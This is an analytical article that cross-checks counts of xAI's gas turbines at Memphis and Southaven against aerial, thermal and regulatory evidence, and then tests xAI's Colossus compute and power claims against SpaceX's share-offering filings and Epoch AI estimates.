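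In May 2025 the chamber of commerce announced that xAI would remove some of its turbines. Hardiman, in *XAI removing some turbines in next two months*, reported that the company had been running them under the 364-day exemption. The same week, the Southern Environmental Law Center published records of a plan for 40 to 90 turbines, with up to 1.56 GW of capacity, at xAI's second Memphis site. Its *Musk's xAI explores another massive methane gas turbine installation* (2025) acknowledged that the records were a consultant's outline for pollution modelling, not yet a permit application. xAI did expand on that scale, but it put its next turbines in Mississippi, where it reached 69 temporary ones and has a permit for 41 permanent ones.

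On June 17, SELC gave xAI formal notice that the NAACP intended to sue over the Memphis turbines. The accompanying statement, NAACP's *Elon Musk's xAI threatened with lawsuit over air pollution* (2025), said new satellite images showed three larger turbines in place of some smaller ones. The number of turbines can therefore fall while their total capacity stays the same or even rises.

The county granted the permit for 15 turbines in July. Ars Technica's report, *xAI data center gets air permit to run 15 turbines*, compared the permit with images from July 1 that showed 24 turbines on site, at least nine more than it covered. Some of the turbines counted may not have been running. Each permitted turbine has a nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW, so the 15 total 247 MW, or 59% of the 422 MW that SELC had given for all 35. According to the NAACP's later notice, Colossus 1 was running on permitted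 turbines and grid power by the end of that summer.

### What a hot exhaust proves

Gillies reports that SELC's photographer worked from an aeroplane with a handheld thermal camera. An ordinary photograph shows how many turbines there are, and a thermal one taken on the same flight shows which of them are hot. At Southaven on October 31, 2025, the ordinary photograph showed 18 turbines and the thermal one showed at least nine running. The lawyers could also tell the models apart by their stacks. Five of the nine had the round stack of the SMT-130, a gas turbine made by Solar, and four had the rectangular stack of the larger TM2500.

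A very hot stack is strong evidence that the turbine is running or stopped shortly before, but weak evidence of its output, since a turbine at part load also has a hot exhaust. Two flights in a year can't establish how many hours the turbines ran, because the company could have run all of them or none in between. Thermal cameras also don't measure emissions, and two exhausts could look much alike even if one had twelve times the concentration of nitrogen oxides. At Southaven, the SMT-130s have catalytic controls, and xAI's permit application lists about 2 parts per million of nitrogen oxides for such turbines. The TM2500s have only water injection, and xAI's consultant put them at 25 parts per million.

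For output, the count gives an upper bound if the models are known. In September 2025 xAI's consultant gave Mississippi's regulator a rating for each model, which the NAACP's notice repeats. For the 18 turbines on site:

(7 × 16.5 MW) + (10 × 25 MW) + (1 × 35 MW) = 400.5 MW

For the nine that SELC saw running:

(5 × 16.5 MW) + (4 × 25 MW) = 182.5 MW

The first sum is an upper limit on what the whole plant could have produced that day. The second is an upper limit for only the nine turbines, and SELC said "at least" nine, so it may have missed some. For Memphis, SELC's release gives only a total. At the average of 12.1 MW per turbine, the 15 turbines in the mayor's count could have supplied about 181 MW, and the 33 in the thermal camera count about 398 MW. None of these figures limits the number of chips in the data centers, because they could also draw power from the grid.

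The consultant later gave the regulator lower figures for the same 18 turbines, totaling about 354 MW. The NAACP's notice records both totals without explaining the difference. The consultant had probably switched from nameplate capacity to expected output. The 2026 state order lists both measures, giving an SMT-130 a nameplate capacity of 16.48 MW and an "expected local power output" of 13 MW. For the first 18 turbines, the totals are 405 MW and 364 MW.

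### Southaven: a plant that grew from 18 turbines to 69

xAI's subsidiary MZX Tech acquired the Southaven site in July 2025. It planned a permanent gas plant of 1.2 GW, which would need a permit before construction, and wanted to use portable turbines until then. On July 29 the Mississippi Department of Environmental Quality (MDEQ) agreed that these would be exempt if each stayed on its trailer and left within 12 months. It also "implored" xAI to keep pollution down, because the county already had air quality problems. The first three turbines arrived on August 1. According to the NAACP's notice, neither xAI nor MDEQ had made any public announcement about them by the following February.

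Outsiders counted the turbines using photographs and emails obtained through public records requests. In August the consultant told MDEQ to expect 16 turbines, then raised the number to 17 in early September and to 18 a few days later. On December 11 the consultant wrote that nine more were coming, for a total of 27. The first 18 were operational, and the other nine would not start until they had pollution controls.

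Floodlight's reporter Evan Simon wanted to film the plant with a drone because it can hover and costs less than a plane. He got a commercial drone licence, practised for many hours, and rented a thermal drone of the kind search and rescue teams use. A winter storm delayed the trip. The airspace limit at a nearby park kept the drone from flying high enough above the trees, and Simon didn't want to deal with security guards while flying from the public road. Krystal Polk, who owned a house across the street from the plant, offered her backyard. She had never seen the plant properly because of the fences and trees.

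The footage, from late January 2026, shows several stacks glowing like what Simon called "giant burning candles". At least 15 of the 27 turbines were running, according to Floodlight's *A different set of rules*. That fits the consultant's email, which had 18 ready to run, but a total of 15 can't show whether any of the nine newer turbines had started. (Simon also filmed Colossus 1 in Memphis, where some of the 15 *permitted* turbines were running. The two fifteens have nothing to do with each other.)

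On January 15, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) restated in a final rule that turbines like these need a permit, writing that an exemption "could leave these engines subject to no emission standards at all". Emails already showed that xAI had been using turbines since at least November, and Floodlight's drone footage, filmed nearly two weeks after the rule, showed that it was still using them. Bruce Buckheit, the former EPA enforcement head who had checked the footage, called this "a violation of the law".

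xAI didn't reply to Floodlight's requests for comment. The EPA declined to discuss the turbines and referred questions about permits to local authorities. MDEQ said the turbines were mobile units under state law, and that nothing in the EPA's rule changed this.

A satellite image from February 9 again showed 27 turbines, and the NAACP sent its notice four days later. In March the state granted a permit for the 41 permanent turbines, a decision that NAACP (2026) condemned. From late March xAI also brought in temporary turbines much faster than before, and outside figures began to diverge:

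- The complaint that the NAACP (2026) filed in federal court on April 14 still had at least 27.
- On May 6 the NAACP asked the court to halt the turbines at once, and Southern Environmental Law Center's *NAACP asks court for emergency action to stop illegal air pollution* (2026) gave the total as 33.
- SELC's litigation director had 59 on June 17. Meyer (2026), in *Community health is at risk as Trump admin defends illegal xAI pollution*, added that the US Justice Department, which was backing xAI in court, didn't dispute this.
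- Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026) also had 59 on July 14, from communications between regulators and xAI's representatives.

### Scoring the counts

On July 30, 2026 the state and MZX Tech signed the Mississippi Commission on Environmental Quality's *Agreed Order* (2026). Its appendix lists 69 temporary turbines. The state compiled the list from xAI's own reports, so it is a company's disclosure to its regulator and not the result of an inspection. It makes it possible to work out how many turbines were on site on any given day:

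| Date | Outside figure | State list for that date |
|---|---|---|
| October 31, 2025 | 18, aerial photograph (NAACP) | 18 |
| Late January 2026 | 27, drone and records (Floodlight) | 27 |
| February 9, 2026 | 27, satellite image (NAACP) | 27 |
| April 14, 2026 | at least 27, complaint (NAACP) | 37 |
| May 6, 2026 | 33 (Southern Environmental Law Center) | 54 |
| June 17, 2026 | 59 (Meyer) | 60 |
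| July 14, 2026 | 59, correspondence (Reuters) | 67 |

The figures supported by dated pictures were exactly right. SELC and Floodlight had the consultant's emails when they published, so they knew what total to expect. However, anyone can recount the turbines in the photographs. The pictures also support the state's list, which otherwise relies on xAI's own statements.

The later figures were too low because they were out of date. The list reaches 33 turbines on March 25, six weeks before SELC used that number. The 21 turbines that SELC missed on May 6 had a combined nameplate capacity of 590 MW, more than the whole fleet had in February. SELC is suing xAI and had every reason to report the higher number, but apparently didn't know it. The state may not have known either. Mississippi Today's *State sets dates to retire temporary xAI turbines* (2026) reports that xAI added turbines without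 telling MDEQ in advance, and that MDEQ said the company didn't have to.

Some headlines were unfair to xAI. The company said in January that it was running 27 unpermitted turbines for Colossus 2. Reuters later reported that xAI had installed 59 turbines, and *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted* (Stanciuc, 2026) compared the two numbers. But according to the state's list, there were 27 turbines at Southaven from January 6 to March 23, so xAI's figure was correct when the company gave it, and the fleet grew afterward. The headline also described the 59 turbines as running, while Reuters described them as installed.

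The capacity figures are reasonably consistent. The NAACP's notice gave "at least 495 MW" for the 27 turbines, and the state's list gives 576 MW nameplate and 505 MW of expected local output, so the lawyers evidently used the lower measure. *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*, Gaffney's feature in *Scientific American*, gives roughly 1,775 MW for all 69 turbines, which agrees with their combined nameplate capacity of 1,776 MW. This isn't an independent check, because Gaffney relied on the regulators' count.

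The list has at least one discrepancy. In September 2025 the consultant described the eighteenth turbine as an M35 that had yet to arrive, but the order includes no M35 and dates the first 18 turbines to August. Perhaps xAI swapped or renamed the machine, but the exact days may still be unreliable.

xAI's own statements and the state order confirm that it ran unpermitted turbines at Southaven, but nobody has published operating logs that could confirm how many were running. SELC saw nine running on October 31, and Floodlight saw 15 in January. Both counts are minimums, and neither exceeds the 18 turbines that the consultant called operational.

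There is no list of turbines for Memphis like the one for Southaven. xAI's consultant did not dispute the photographic count of 35 turbines in Memphis and defended them as legal. The thermal count of 33 contradicts the mayor's figure of 15. The thermal image is much better evidence than a second-hand statement, but no later disclosure has resolved the discrepancy. SELC's figure of 422 MW and the figure of 24 turbines for July 2025 have not been tested either.

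Hardiman (2026) reported in *SpaceXAI removes 11 controversial turbines from Southaven* that xAI had removed 11 turbines from Southaven by August 31, 2026. That count matches the order, which has 11 retirement dates between August 18 and August 28. The removals leave 58 turbines, and the next retirement date is December 17.

Future counts at Southaven will be harder to interpret. xAI is building the 41 permitted turbines on the same land, so a hot stack will no longer be evidence of an unpermitted turbine unless the analyst can tell which machine it belongs to. *Elon Musk's xAI installs eight converted jet engines* (Tom's Hardware, November 2026) reported new machines at the Mississippi site. *Air permit being discussed for Mississippi SpaceXAI* (Yepez, 2026) reported a fact-finding effort on the effects of a proposed power plant for a Southaven data center.

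### The argument that temporary turbines need no permit

Since early 2025, the main dispute has been more about the law than the number of turbines. Memphis officials relied on the 364-day exemption. SELC replied that the officials had never been able to name an exemption that applied to turbines this large. The county's permit for 15 turbines and the removal of others made the Memphis dispute much less urgent but did not resolve the legal question.

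Mississippi's exemption relied on the turbines being both "mobile", because they sat on trailers, and "temporary", because each would leave within 12 months. SELC's lawyers argued that the state was stretching a federal exemption for portable engines meant for much smaller machines. Federal rules define a stationary turbine as one that is not self-propelled or intended to be propelled *while performing its function*, and a turbine on a trailer doesn't generate power while it is being moved.

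The July order relaxed the 12-month condition because supply problems had delayed some of the permanent turbines. It let the 13 SMT-130s with catalytic controls stay longer than a year, until December 31, 2026. Three of them got five extra months. All the other temporary turbines must stop within a year of arriving, the last of them in July 2027. In the order, the state and MZX Tech also agree that the company had not violated Mississippi's permit rules. In the Memphis Flyer's *Environmental groups call out SpaceXAI and MDEQ over Agreed Order*, environmental groups said the order would allow another year of "illegal air pollution".

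The NAACP's suit seeks pollution controls, a halt to the turbines until they have permits, and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation. In June 2026, the Justice Department asked the court to let it join the case and dismiss it. It argued that the suit threatened national security because the plant supplied AI that the military uses (Mississippi Free Press, *Trump Administration Backs xAI in Southaven Air Pollution Lawsuit*, 2026). In July, the department added that EPA administrator Lee Zeldin supported its motion (Kanu and Wittenberg, *EPA joins DOJ's legal defense of Musk's xAI*, 2026). In January, his agency had restated the permit requirement that the suit seeks to enforce.

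On October 19, Judge Debra M. Brown let the government join the NAACP's pollution suit against xAI but refused to let it end the case (The Dispute Index, *Judge rejects DOJ's claimed power to end the NAACP's xAI pollution suit*, 2026). The Justice Department then filed a claim against the NAACP, asking the court to declare that the government has the power to end the case (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026).

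On October 30 Brown also rejected xAI's own motion to dismiss. She ruled that the plant isn't a mobile source under the federal rules incorporated into Mississippi's air-quality plan, so the turbines aren't exempt on that ground. xAI said it had relied on MDEQ's letter of July 2025. Brown accepted that the regulator had "fairly notified" the company of its view but held that the court wasn't bound by it, according to *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026). The early ruling is a serious defeat for the mobile-source argument, but the court has yet to decide whether xAI is liable or owes any penalty. Law360's *XAI, SpaceX Sued Over Data Center Plant's 'Intrusive' Noises* describes a separate proposed class action that residents have brought over noise.

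### What anyone has measured in the air

The large pollution figures in the dispute are calculations of what the turbines *could* emit in a year, based on their models and pollution controls. Earthjustice's *Illegal Pollution from Data Center Power Plants Shouldn't Harm Our Communities* gives more than 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides and 19 tons of formaldehyde for the 27 turbines at Southaven. SELC's figures for 33 turbines were 2,507 and 25 tons. By the October ruling, the headline of Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gave over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 tons of formaldehyde.

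Actual emissions depend on how long and how hard the turbines run, which thermal images don't show. Still, the turbines' potential emissions are high enough to make some of the lawyers' claims plausible. The largest industrial source of nitrogen oxides in the Memphis area, a chemical plant, reported 743 tons in the EPA's 2020 inventory. The 27 turbines would match that by emitting 44% of their potential, and the 33 turbines by emitting 30%.

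Measurements of the outside air are scarcer and harder to attribute to the turbines. In August 2025, the TIME investigation *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025) reported data that tied the Memphis site to surges in pollution in a nearby Black community. A year later, xAI told SuperTalk, a Mississippi radio network, that monitoring showed local air quality meeting or exceeding EPA standards. The county around Southaven had recorded ozone slightly above the federal limit in 2024, before the first turbine arrived there. A monitor in the neighbourhood picks up pollution from traffic, the airport and the refinery as well as the turbines, so its readings, good or bad, are weak evidence of what xAI's stacks emit.

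Testing the exhaust would be more informative. The July order required xAI to begin testing for nitrogen dioxide, carbon monoxide and volatile organic compounds within 60 days and to send the results to MDEQ. The order applies only to the 14 SMT-130s, which have the best controls on the site. It doesn't require emissions tests of the other 55 turbines, most of which are rated at 30 MW and none of which has a catalyst.

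## xAI's Colossus claims checked against a share-offering filing

In 2026 SpaceX, which had just bought xAI, prepared to sell shares to the public and had to describe its data centers to investors. Until then, most of the numbers for these sites had come from Elon Musk's posts and from outsiders using satellite images. SpaceX's filings give chip counts and megawatts for one cluster (group of chips) at Colossus 1 and two at Colossus 2, plus a forecast for the next expansion. These figures can be used to check both Musk's claims and those of the people who doubted him.

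This section mainly uses SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1. SpaceX had also sent the regulator confidential drafts on March 30 and May 7, and the changes between the versions are informative. The figures are an imperfect check on xAI's claims because SpaceX gives no start dates with them and gives its megawatts as "compute power", a term that needs some interpretation.

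### Colossus 1: the right number, probably too early

In the usual account, xAI took over a closed Electrolux factory in Memphis in 2024 and filled it with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days. *xAI's Colossus Cluster*, a newsletter article by measuredai, dates the opening to July. It repeats the claim by xAI and Nvidia, which sold the chips, that Colossus is the largest fully operational AI training cluster on Earth.

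Some people doubted the claim that summer because the site had so little power. The local utility's existing substation there could supply only 8 MW. By Epoch AI's figures, an H100 needs about 1.39 kW of IT power, so 8 MW would run fewer than 6,000 of them, with nothing left for cooling. xAI made up at least part of the difference with gas turbines. The substation's capacity was therefore good evidence of how little grid power the site had, but it couldn't establish how many chips were running.

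Epoch AI's database entry for the site, *Colossus 1*, lists 25,000 H100e and 35 MW of IT power on August 11, 2024, then 100,000 H100e and 139 MW on September 2. If these figures are right, no more than a quarter of the chips were running in July. Epoch AI also lists Google's Papillion data center at 80,000 H100e on August 11, so Colossus 1 was not yet the largest site, though it had passed Papillion by September 2.

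SpaceX repeats the figure of 122 days but doesn't say when the count began. The first construction that Epoch AI noticed was a new road on April 24, and 122 days after that is August 24, which falls between the two dates in Epoch's timeline. For the 122 days to end by July 31, xAI would have had to start by March 31. It could have been working indoors by then, hidden from satellites. But the simplest explanation that fits all the evidence is that xAI switched on some of the chips in July and had all 100,000 running around the end of August, which would make Musk's number right and the popular date about a month early.

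SpaceX puts the first cluster at approximately 100,000 H100s and 130 MW. Epoch AI's estimate of 139 MW is 7% higher. If SpaceX's figure covers only the servers, as Epoch AI believes it does for Colossus 2, the equivalent IT power is 130 × 1.14 = 148 MW, and Epoch AI's estimate is 6% too low.

The comparison is a fair test of Epoch AI's assumption about how much power an H100 server uses, but it provides very little evidence about whether outsiders could have counted the chips. Epoch AI's power estimate for 200,000 chips is exactly twice its estimate for 100,000, so it evidently calculated the power from the number of chips, and it lists a post by Musk as its source for the mix of chips.

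### The enlarged site that Anthropic rented

xAI soon added more chips. Epoch AI has 150,000 H100s and 50,000 H200s online by February 17, 2025, the day on which the company reported running jobs on more than 150,000 GPUs. In July 2025 it adds 30,000 of the newer B200s, for a total of 230,000 chips, 276,000 H100e and 340 MW of IT power.

Epoch AI then temporarily lowered its estimate for the site from 340 MW to 268 MW. An image from September 17, 2025 showed that xAI had removed some of its air-cooled chillers while it was still installing large cooling towers, and a third substation didn't appear to be connected. Epoch AI restored the 340 MW estimate from November 7, when it expected the substation to be in use. This part of the timeline relies most on images. No company statement mentions the dip, and nobody has confirmed or denied it.

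In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1. Epoch AI reports that Anthropic said the site had more than 300 MW of power and over 220,000 GPUs. SpaceX's AI business also announced 220,000 GPUs, according to the technology site Wccftech. Epoch AI's figures of 230,000 chips and 340 MW fit both statements. But Anthropic presumably got its GPU count from SpaceX, and Epoch AI had got its breakdown of the chips from Musk, so the agreement on chips mostly shows that the company's account is consistent.

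The power figure is a slightly better test, though it is unclear what the 300 MW measures. Epoch AI presumes it is IT power, but it could also be server power, which would be 340 ÷ 1.14 = 298 MW. The site's grid supply is also 300 MW, according to Thomas, who adds about 198 MW from 12 gas turbines that a satellite picture showed still in place, for a total of about 500 MW. At a peak PUE of 1.4, 340 MW of IT power needs 476 MW for the whole site, so the chips and the power supply are at least compatible, and this comparison uses equipment that anyone can count.

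Anthropic's contract is stronger evidence that the machines work, because a customer paying $1.25 billion a month would soon notice if the chips weren't running. According to the S-1, quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic pays that fee until May 2029 for capacity at both Colossus sites, with a reduced fee in May and June 2026 while the capacity ramped up. Either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice.

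### Colossus 2 before the dispute

xAI bought a warehouse of a million square feet in Memphis in March 2025 for its second site. By September SemiAnalysis was treating it as the future first gigawatt data center, and the trade press passed this on in a stronger form. CRE Daily's *Colossus 2 Becomes Fastest Growing AI Data Center In The World* reported that 200 MW was "already live" and that more than a gigawatt would follow by the end of the quarter.

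SemiAnalysis' *xAI's Colossus 2* gives a much slower schedule for the power, tracking the generators xAI was getting through the turbine company Solaris. Of the 1,140 MW ordered, about 240 MW was for Colossus 1, and the other 900 MW belonged to a joint venture owned 50.1% by Solaris and 49.9% by xAI. About 460 MW was in operation or under construction, and Solaris expected more than 1.1 GW to be fully operating by the second quarter of 2027. SemiAnalysis thought xAI would probably take another 425 MW and have over 1.5 GW of "total gross power".

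These are nameplate figures for turbines, some of them at the other site, and the computers would get much less. At a peak PUE of 1.4 the joint venture's 900 MW could support about 640 MW of IT power, with no turbine held in reserve. SemiAnalysis was right that power would arrive on this scale. It was too cautious about how fast, because xAI didn't wait for the Solaris order: the temporary turbines at Southaven reached 1,776 MW of nameplate capacity in the summer of 2026. (SemiAnalysis had noticed that Solaris was already leasing machines from other companies to deliver faster.)

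The claim that 200 MW was live in September is more doubtful, because early that month the site probably had only the cooling for it. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* describes a picture from September 8 that shows 121 air-cooled chillers, enough for about 200 MW, but several of the gas turbines weren't fully connected. The turbines didn't look connected, or the battery facility complete, until a picture from October 19, and Epoch AI dates the first cluster from then.

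### "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world"

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, adding, "First Gigawatt training cluster in the world. Upgrades to 1.5GW in April." 3DTested's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* reproduces the post.

Epoch AI replied that a satellite picture showed only about 350 MW of cooling capacity. That is too little to run a gigawatt of computers for long. Epoch AI didn't dispute that Colossus 2 was running, and it expected the site to reach a gigawatt before its rivals at Amazon and OpenAI, but later than Musk said.

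The cooling model could be off by as much as a factor of two, and cold January air helps machines that cool by blowing outdoor air over coils. But even doubling the estimate gives only 700 MW.

The power supply also indicates that Colossus 2 couldn't have drawn a gigawatt on January 17, even counting its fans and lights, and this argument doesn't depend on a cooling model. Thomas, whose account includes a picture from May 2026, found that Colossus 2 had no utility power and relied on the Southaven turbines. In mid-January, the 27 turbines there had a nameplate capacity of 576 MW and an expected output of 505 MW. The site's batteries can store electricity and smooth out the load, but they don't generate any.

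Musk may have meant something else by "gigawatt". SpaceX's later figures make it possible to work out what each reading would have given, depending on whether the second cluster had started yet. The table uses Epoch AI's 340 MW for Colossus 1, its factor of 1.14 between server and IT power, and its default peak PUE of 1.4:

| Reading of "gigawatt" | First cluster only | Both clusters |
|---|---|---|
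| Server power, Colossus 2 | 210 MW | 430 MW |
| IT power, Colossus 2 | 239 MW | 490 MW |
| Total facility power, Colossus 2 | 335 MW | 686 MW |
| Server power, both sites | 508 MW | 728 MW |
| IT power, both sites | 579 MW | 830 MW |
| Total facility power, both sites | 811 MW | 1,162 MW |

Only the last figure reaches a gigawatt. It requires counting Colossus 1 as part of the same cluster, adding all the overhead at both sites, and assuming that the second cluster was already running. It also assumes 686 MW for Colossus 2, which is more than its turbines could deliver. Using the turbines' nameplate capacity instead, the total is 476 + 576 = 1,052 MW, and using their expected output, it is 981 MW. Although that would be close enough to a gigawatt for a social media post, the post named Colossus 2, and a reader would probably not have guessed that the figure included an older site.

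The S-1 suggests another reading, because SpaceX's glossary defines "gigawatt-scale" facilities as those "designed to generate, transmit, or consume approximately one gigawatt or more". By that definition, a site drawing a quarter of a gigawatt can be gigawatt-scale if it is designed to reach about one gigawatt. The company uses the phrase repeatedly, and says it was the first to deploy a "coherent gigawatt-scale AI training cluster". That claim could be defended under the glossary's definition, but Musk did not use the word "scale" in his post, and he said the cluster was operational.

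### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX describes Colossus 2 in three steps:

- The first cluster had approximately 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 MW of compute power, and came online in 91 days.
- The second had 110,000 GB300s and 220 MW, and took 64 days.
- The next phase, "once fully operational", would add at least 220,000 more GB300s and over 400 MW.

The first two are statements about what xAI had already built, and the third is a forecast.

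The day counts are less useful than they seem. Epoch AI saw land clearing at the site on February 28, 2025, 233 days before the October picture. If the first cluster came online around then, the 91 days began in July and left out the purchase of the building and the early construction. SpaceX compares its day counts with an industry benchmark of about two years for a new 100 MW data center. That benchmark is for building on an empty field, but xAI started with a warehouse.

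"Compute power" is harder to interpret. SpaceX's March draft, *Space Exploration Technologies*, defines a related measure, "Nameplate Compute Draw", as the number of GPUs installed multiplied by the "all-in power draw" of each. This measure excludes cooling, power distribution losses, lighting and other facility overhead, so compute power is almost certainly not total facility power. It could be server power, as Epoch AI believes, or IT power.

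SpaceX's figures work out to 1.91 kilowatts per GB200 and 2.0 per GB300. Epoch AI's estimate for Meta's site at Aiken implies 2.2 kilowatts of IT power, or 1.94 kilowatts of server power, per B300, which is the same generation of chip as the GB300. SpaceX's 2.0 is 3% above the server figure and 10% below the IT figure, so Epoch AI's reading seems somewhat more likely. If that reading is wrong, all of Epoch AI's figures for the SpaceX site in this period are about 14% too high.

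SpaceX also defines the measure by installed chips and says it doesn't represent actual consumption. If "compute power" is defined the same way, the securities filing doesn't show how much of the hardware was running on a given day.

In March SpaceX said in a draft of the filing that its two sites together provided 0.7 GW of compute power. The two clusters at Colossus 2 account for 430 MW, which leaves about 270 MW for Colossus 1. Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 1 is equivalent to 298 MW of server power, which would bring the total to 728 MW, or 0.7 GW when rounded. The match supports Epoch AI's figure only modestly, because any figure from 220 to 320 MW for Colossus 1 would also give a total that rounds to 0.7 GW.

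SpaceX's *Space Exploration Technologies*, a second draft dated May 7, changed the combined figure to approximately 1.0 GW. That is about 270 MW more than the two clusters and Colossus 1 can account for, so xAI had apparently installed around two-thirds of the next phase by then. In May SpaceX wrote of the next phase "once operational", and by June 1 it had added the word "fully", which makes sense if part of the phase was already running.

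In the same March draft, the company claims a "gigawatt-scale" cluster and 0.7 GW for both sites combined, within a few sentences of each other. Ten weeks after Musk's announcement, SpaceX's own figure for everything it had in Memphis was 30% short of a gigawatt.

### When the second cluster started

SpaceX doesn't say when the second cluster came online, but its draft of March 30, 2026 describes the cluster in the past tense, so it was online by then.

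The earliest date the second cluster could have started is less certain. In a picture from January 13, four days before Musk's post, Epoch AI saw a new, almost complete array of large fans beside the first building and two more under construction. In a picture from April 6, the first array was finished and running. Epoch AI matches that array to the second cluster, so it counts only the first cluster in January. By this account, the second cluster started between mid-January and the end of March.

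Counting 64 days from October 19, when the first cluster was apparently running, gives December 22. That is roughly the earliest date that fits, because SpaceX says the second cluster followed the first, but not that work on it began the next day. Musk's January announcement that Colossus 2 was "now operational" is a little odd if nothing had changed, since the first cluster had been running for about three months. xAI may have just switched on part of the second cluster, using the extra chillers that also appear in the January picture. This is speculation, but the evidence doesn't exclude it.

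The uncertainty about when the second cluster started matters more for Epoch AI's claim than for Musk's. If it started after January 17, the site had 239 MW of IT power that day, and 350 MW of cooling capacity would be about right, with some equipment spare or waiting for the next chips. If it was already at full power, the two clusters needed at least 490 MW of cooling, and Epoch AI's figure was too low by a factor of 1.4. That is unlikely, because the turbines couldn't have powered both clusters at full load with a peak PUE of 1.4. A partly running second cluster would fit all the evidence.

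Musk's claim overstated Colossus 2's capacity by a factor of two to four, whichever date is used. The site had 239 MW of IT power, or 490 MW at most.

The site also fell short of the 1.5 GW forecast in the same post. On April 6, Epoch AI put its IT power at 490 MW, about a third of the forecast. On May 7, SpaceX put the combined compute power of both sites at about 1.0 GW.

### A timeline rebuilt from the filing

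Anyone who now compares Epoch AI's timeline with the S-1 will find that they agree almost perfectly. They have to, because Epoch AI rebuilt the timeline from the S-1:

| Stage | SpaceX, running total | × 1.14 | Epoch AI's IT power |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cluster | 210 MW | 239.4 MW | 239 MW |
| Second cluster added | 430 MW | 490.2 MW | 490 MW |
| Next phase added | 830 MW | 946.2 MW | 946 MW |

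Epoch AI's computing capacity figures also come from the filing. Epoch AI counts each of these chips as about 2.53 H100e, and multiplying SpaceX's running totals of 110,000, 220,000 and 440,000 chips by that factor gives its estimates of 278,000, 556,000 and 1,112,000 H100e. Epoch AI quotes the relevant sentences of the S-1 beside the dates. Using the filing is sensible for giving readers the best current estimate, but the timeline can no longer serve as evidence that Epoch AI's methods work, or as independent confirmation of SpaceX's claims, because it relies on SpaceX's own figures.

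The dates still come from Epoch AI, since SpaceX gives none. Epoch AI also chose to treat the next phase as finished on June 15, 2026. SpaceX had said only that it expected the phase to add "over 400" megawatts. Epoch AI took the 400 as achieved, based on separate estimates that the cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the turbines about 900 MW.

Both estimates are for equipment outside the building, and neither relies on the filing. They are 10% and 5% below the 946 MW that the equipment is supposed to support. Those gaps are well within the method's error, since its 80% range for an estimate of 850 MW is about 610 to 1,190 MW. The range excludes April's 490 MW, so the cooling estimate is decent evidence that xAI expanded the site that spring. But the range includes 700 MW, so the estimate can't show that the expansion was complete.

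The turbine estimate helps with this because adding up generators has little in common with measuring fans. Mississippi's list of turbines also gives some support. It shows that by May 6 the plant had more than 1,160 MW of nameplate capacity, enough for about 830 MW of IT power at a peak PUE of 1.4 with every machine at full output. Still, xAI would have ordered cooling and generation for the same planned load, so both estimates would be too high if the chips arrived late. They measure how many chips the site was ready for, and only xAI, or a customer such as Anthropic, knows how many were there.

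Other counts are higher. Thomas gives roughly 550,000 GPUs for Colossus 2, compared with the 440,000 that SpaceX expected after its next phase. The newsletter measuredai gives 770,000 for the whole complex by early 2026, which is the sum of that 550,000 and the 220,000 at Colossus 1. SpaceX's figures imply about 450,000 chips at the two sites in March, when the second cluster was online but the next phase was not. The larger totals probably include chips that xAI had announced or ordered but not yet installed.

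### A check on the cost

The filings also allow a rough test of Epoch AI's cost estimates, which is rare because companies seldom separate their AI spending so cleanly. SpaceX reported capital expenditure for its AI segment of $0.5 billion in 2023, $5.6 billion in 2024, $12.7 billion in 2025 and $7.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026:

0.5 + 5.6 + 12.7 + 7.7 = $26.5 billion

In early April 2026, Epoch AI's estimates for the two sites were $12.9 billion and $18.6 billion. Their total of $31.5 billion is 19% more than SpaceX had spent, but the two totals don't cover exactly the same costs. SpaceX's probably includes payments toward the next phase, and the gap would be wider without them. It might also leave out equipment that xAI leased or that the Solaris venture owned, and counting that equipment would narrow the gap.

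A figure that SpaceX cut from the filing may explain some of the difference. In the March draft, SpaceX put construction costs for the first two clusters at $2.7 million per megawatt, against an industry benchmark of about $12.3 million. By May it had replaced the figure with "considerably lower than industry benchmarks". Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX's IPO filing* reports that the research firm PitchBook also saw the original figure in an earlier draft. At $2.7 million per megawatt, building 430 MW would have cost about $1.2 billion. Epoch AI's standard rate of $12 billion per gigawatt, which is close to the benchmark, gives $5.9 billion for its figure of 490 MW.

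The $4.7 billion difference is about the size of the whole gap. With so many uncertain items on both sides, this could be a coincidence, and SpaceX may have had a reason to delete the number. But a standard construction rate is plausibly too high for a company that moves into an existing warehouse and puts rented turbines on trailers next to it.

### The position in late 2026

Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW from June until November. On November 6, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked it second, behind Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which at 1,037 MW was the first site on the list to pass a gigawatt of IT power.

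The ranking changed within the month, and at the end of November Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 as the largest known AI data center by both IT power (1,246 MW) and computing capacity (1,475,000 H100e). The older figure is still common, including on some of Epoch AI's own pages. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the new figure would mean about 1.7 GW for the whole site. The 1,246 MW is the site's capacity, although the summary describes the site as "drawing" that much. At the usual 60 to 80% of capacity, the average draw would be 750 to 1,000 MW.

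The 300 MW increase looks like about half of a third building. In August, Epoch AI expected that building to be complete in late February 2027 and to bring the site to 1,531 MW and 1,824,000 H100e. The November figures cover 51% of the expected rise in both power and computing capacity. SpaceX's figures in the S-1 stop at the previous phase, so this is the first time since the filing that Epoch AI has had to estimate part of Colossus 2 without them. If SpaceX later discloses how many chips the third building holds, that number will be a better test of Epoch AI's estimates than any of the matches so far.

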